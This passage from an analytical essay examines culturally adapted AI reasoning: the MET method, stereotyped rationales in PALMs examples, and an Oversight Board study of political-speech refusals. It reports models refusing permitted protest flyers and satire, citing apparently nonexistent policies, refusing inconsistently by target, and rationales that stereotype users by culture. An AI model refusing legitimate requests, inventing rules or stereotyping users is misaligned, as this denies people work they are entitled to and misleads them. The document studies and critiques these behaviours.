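To adapt a model's reasoning to the user's language, Lee and colleagues listed 37 moral considerations, including ethical theories, sources of authority and ways of handling conflict, and translated the list into six languages. In *MET*, the model first selects the considerations that fit the situation, then uses them to reason in the user's language. The researchers also trained models on examples of the models' own reasoning that had reached the correct decision. They counted a decision as correct if it fit the values of a character described in the dilemma, so correctness doesn't measure whether people in Korea or Mexico accept the reasoning.

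On the researchers' own benchmark, prompting alone left a small Qwen model's score unchanged at 58.8 out of 100, and training raised it to 62.8. The trained model scored 61.4 without the list of considerations, so the list accounts for only about a third of the improvement.

Lee and colleagues found that different considerations helped in different languages, and they link these differences to culture. For instance, contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between people, helped in Korean and Chinese, and they connect this with Confucian ideas of mutual obligation. But contractarianism is best known from Western philosophy, and if it had helped most in English, that would have been just as easy to explain by culture. Another result also weakens the cultural explanation. Training in Chinese improved the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training in Korean lowered the Chinese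 score by 0.4, while training in either Korean or Hindi, which have similar word order, improved the score in the other by 2.1 points.

The more practical benefit may be that the model reasoned in the user's language more often after training, by 62 percentage points on average. Users need to be able to read a justification to judge it, and translating it doesn't require guessing their values.

### When adaptation turns into stereotyping

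In one *PALMs* training example, a young Indian graduate who wants to learn photography preferred an answer suggesting themed challenges and workshops to one suggesting a logbook. Qwen's rationale connects the workshops with a "collectivist cultural orientation" and respect for experts, but she may just have thought workshops sounded like more fun. Qwen knew her choice before explaining it, so it could probably have linked the logbook to Indian culture too. In another example, a Hispanic man in the United States rejected advice to manage ADHD with schedules and planners, and the rationale suggests that his cultural background may value collective achievement.

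The assistant could treat the daughter in Toronto in the same way. If it infers from her name that she is Punjabi and therefore cites its duty to the whole family, it is telling her what people like her are supposed to value.

Wrong guesses can also cancel the benefit of adapting. With the same invented figures and groups of equal size, giving everyone the honesty reason satisfies 82.5 percent of users. Giving each group its most accepted reason raises this to 87.5 percent if the assistant always identifies the group correctly. If it misidentifies a share *e* of each group, the figure falls to 87.5 − 15*e*, so the gain disappears once the assistant is wrong about one user in three. The calculation leaves out how insulting a wrong guess can be. Even with perfect guesses, 15 percent of group B would get a role reason they reject.

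It is safer for the assistant to respond to what the user has told it. If the daughter writes that her parents went into debt for her training, the assistant can mention the debt without guessing where the family comes from.

### When adaptation imports limits on speech

Adapting to a country can also mean adopting its government's restrictions. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) shows how such restrictions may affect people in other countries. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, and the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom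 and the United States) don't.

The models refused 34 percent of these requests about the restrictive places, compared with 14 percent about the others. Grok 4 Fast refused none, so the pattern isn't inevitable. The models also refused requests about Taiwan unusually often, although Taiwan has strong protections for free speech. When the Board instead asked for opinions about leaders and governments, the models refused 41 percent of requests about each group.

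All the requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address, so the study varied whom the user wanted to criticize but not the user's own culture or location. It therefore doesn't show what happens when a model adapts to its user. The Board also couldn't determine why the models behaved as they did. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a separate study by American university researchers that did vary the language. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it isn't generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on how you define democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had intentionally tried to influence the chatbots.

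The Board's study provides even less evidence about which reasons people accept, because nobody rated the reasons the models gave. These included local laws, safety and company policies, and some of the policies seemed not to exist. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, once citing a rule that covered any political leader, but it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump.

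The study is still a warning for anyone who adapts reasons. Suppose many raters in a country with strict laws approve of "I won't write this, because it would be disrespectful to the king." A model that learned this reason might start refusing to write criticism of other kings, for users in any country. The developer should therefore change only the reason and keep the behavior fixed. The auditor can check this by repeating the Board's requests in several languages and with users in different countries, before and after the change.

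### Leave the reasons alone and disclose their source

The developer can also keep the honesty reason and tell users where it came from. This is reasonable if groups rank the reasons in the same order, or if most people accept the reason even where they prefer another. The linked note might read: "A team in the United States wrote the principle behind this answer, and an AI model wrote the explanation." The developer has to write this note from training records, because a model asked where its reasons came from may make something up.

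In 2024, Meta began telling users when it removes a post because of a government request, as the Oversight Board had recommended, and published evidence that users received the notices. The Board now wants AI companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has influenced an answer, and to name the country concerned. Meta's experience shows that a large company can deliver such notices, but it doesn't show whether people find a decision more acceptable after reading one.

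Disclosure doesn't improve the reason. A reader in Delhi who found the honesty reason odd will still find it odd, and may now also feel that the assistant was made for someone else. Many users will never open the note, and a developer may publish it instead of fixing a serious problem. But a note can accompany any of the other options, and it would be especially useful with adaptation. If the assistant disclosed that it had chosen its reason for a Punjabi family, the daughter could correct it.
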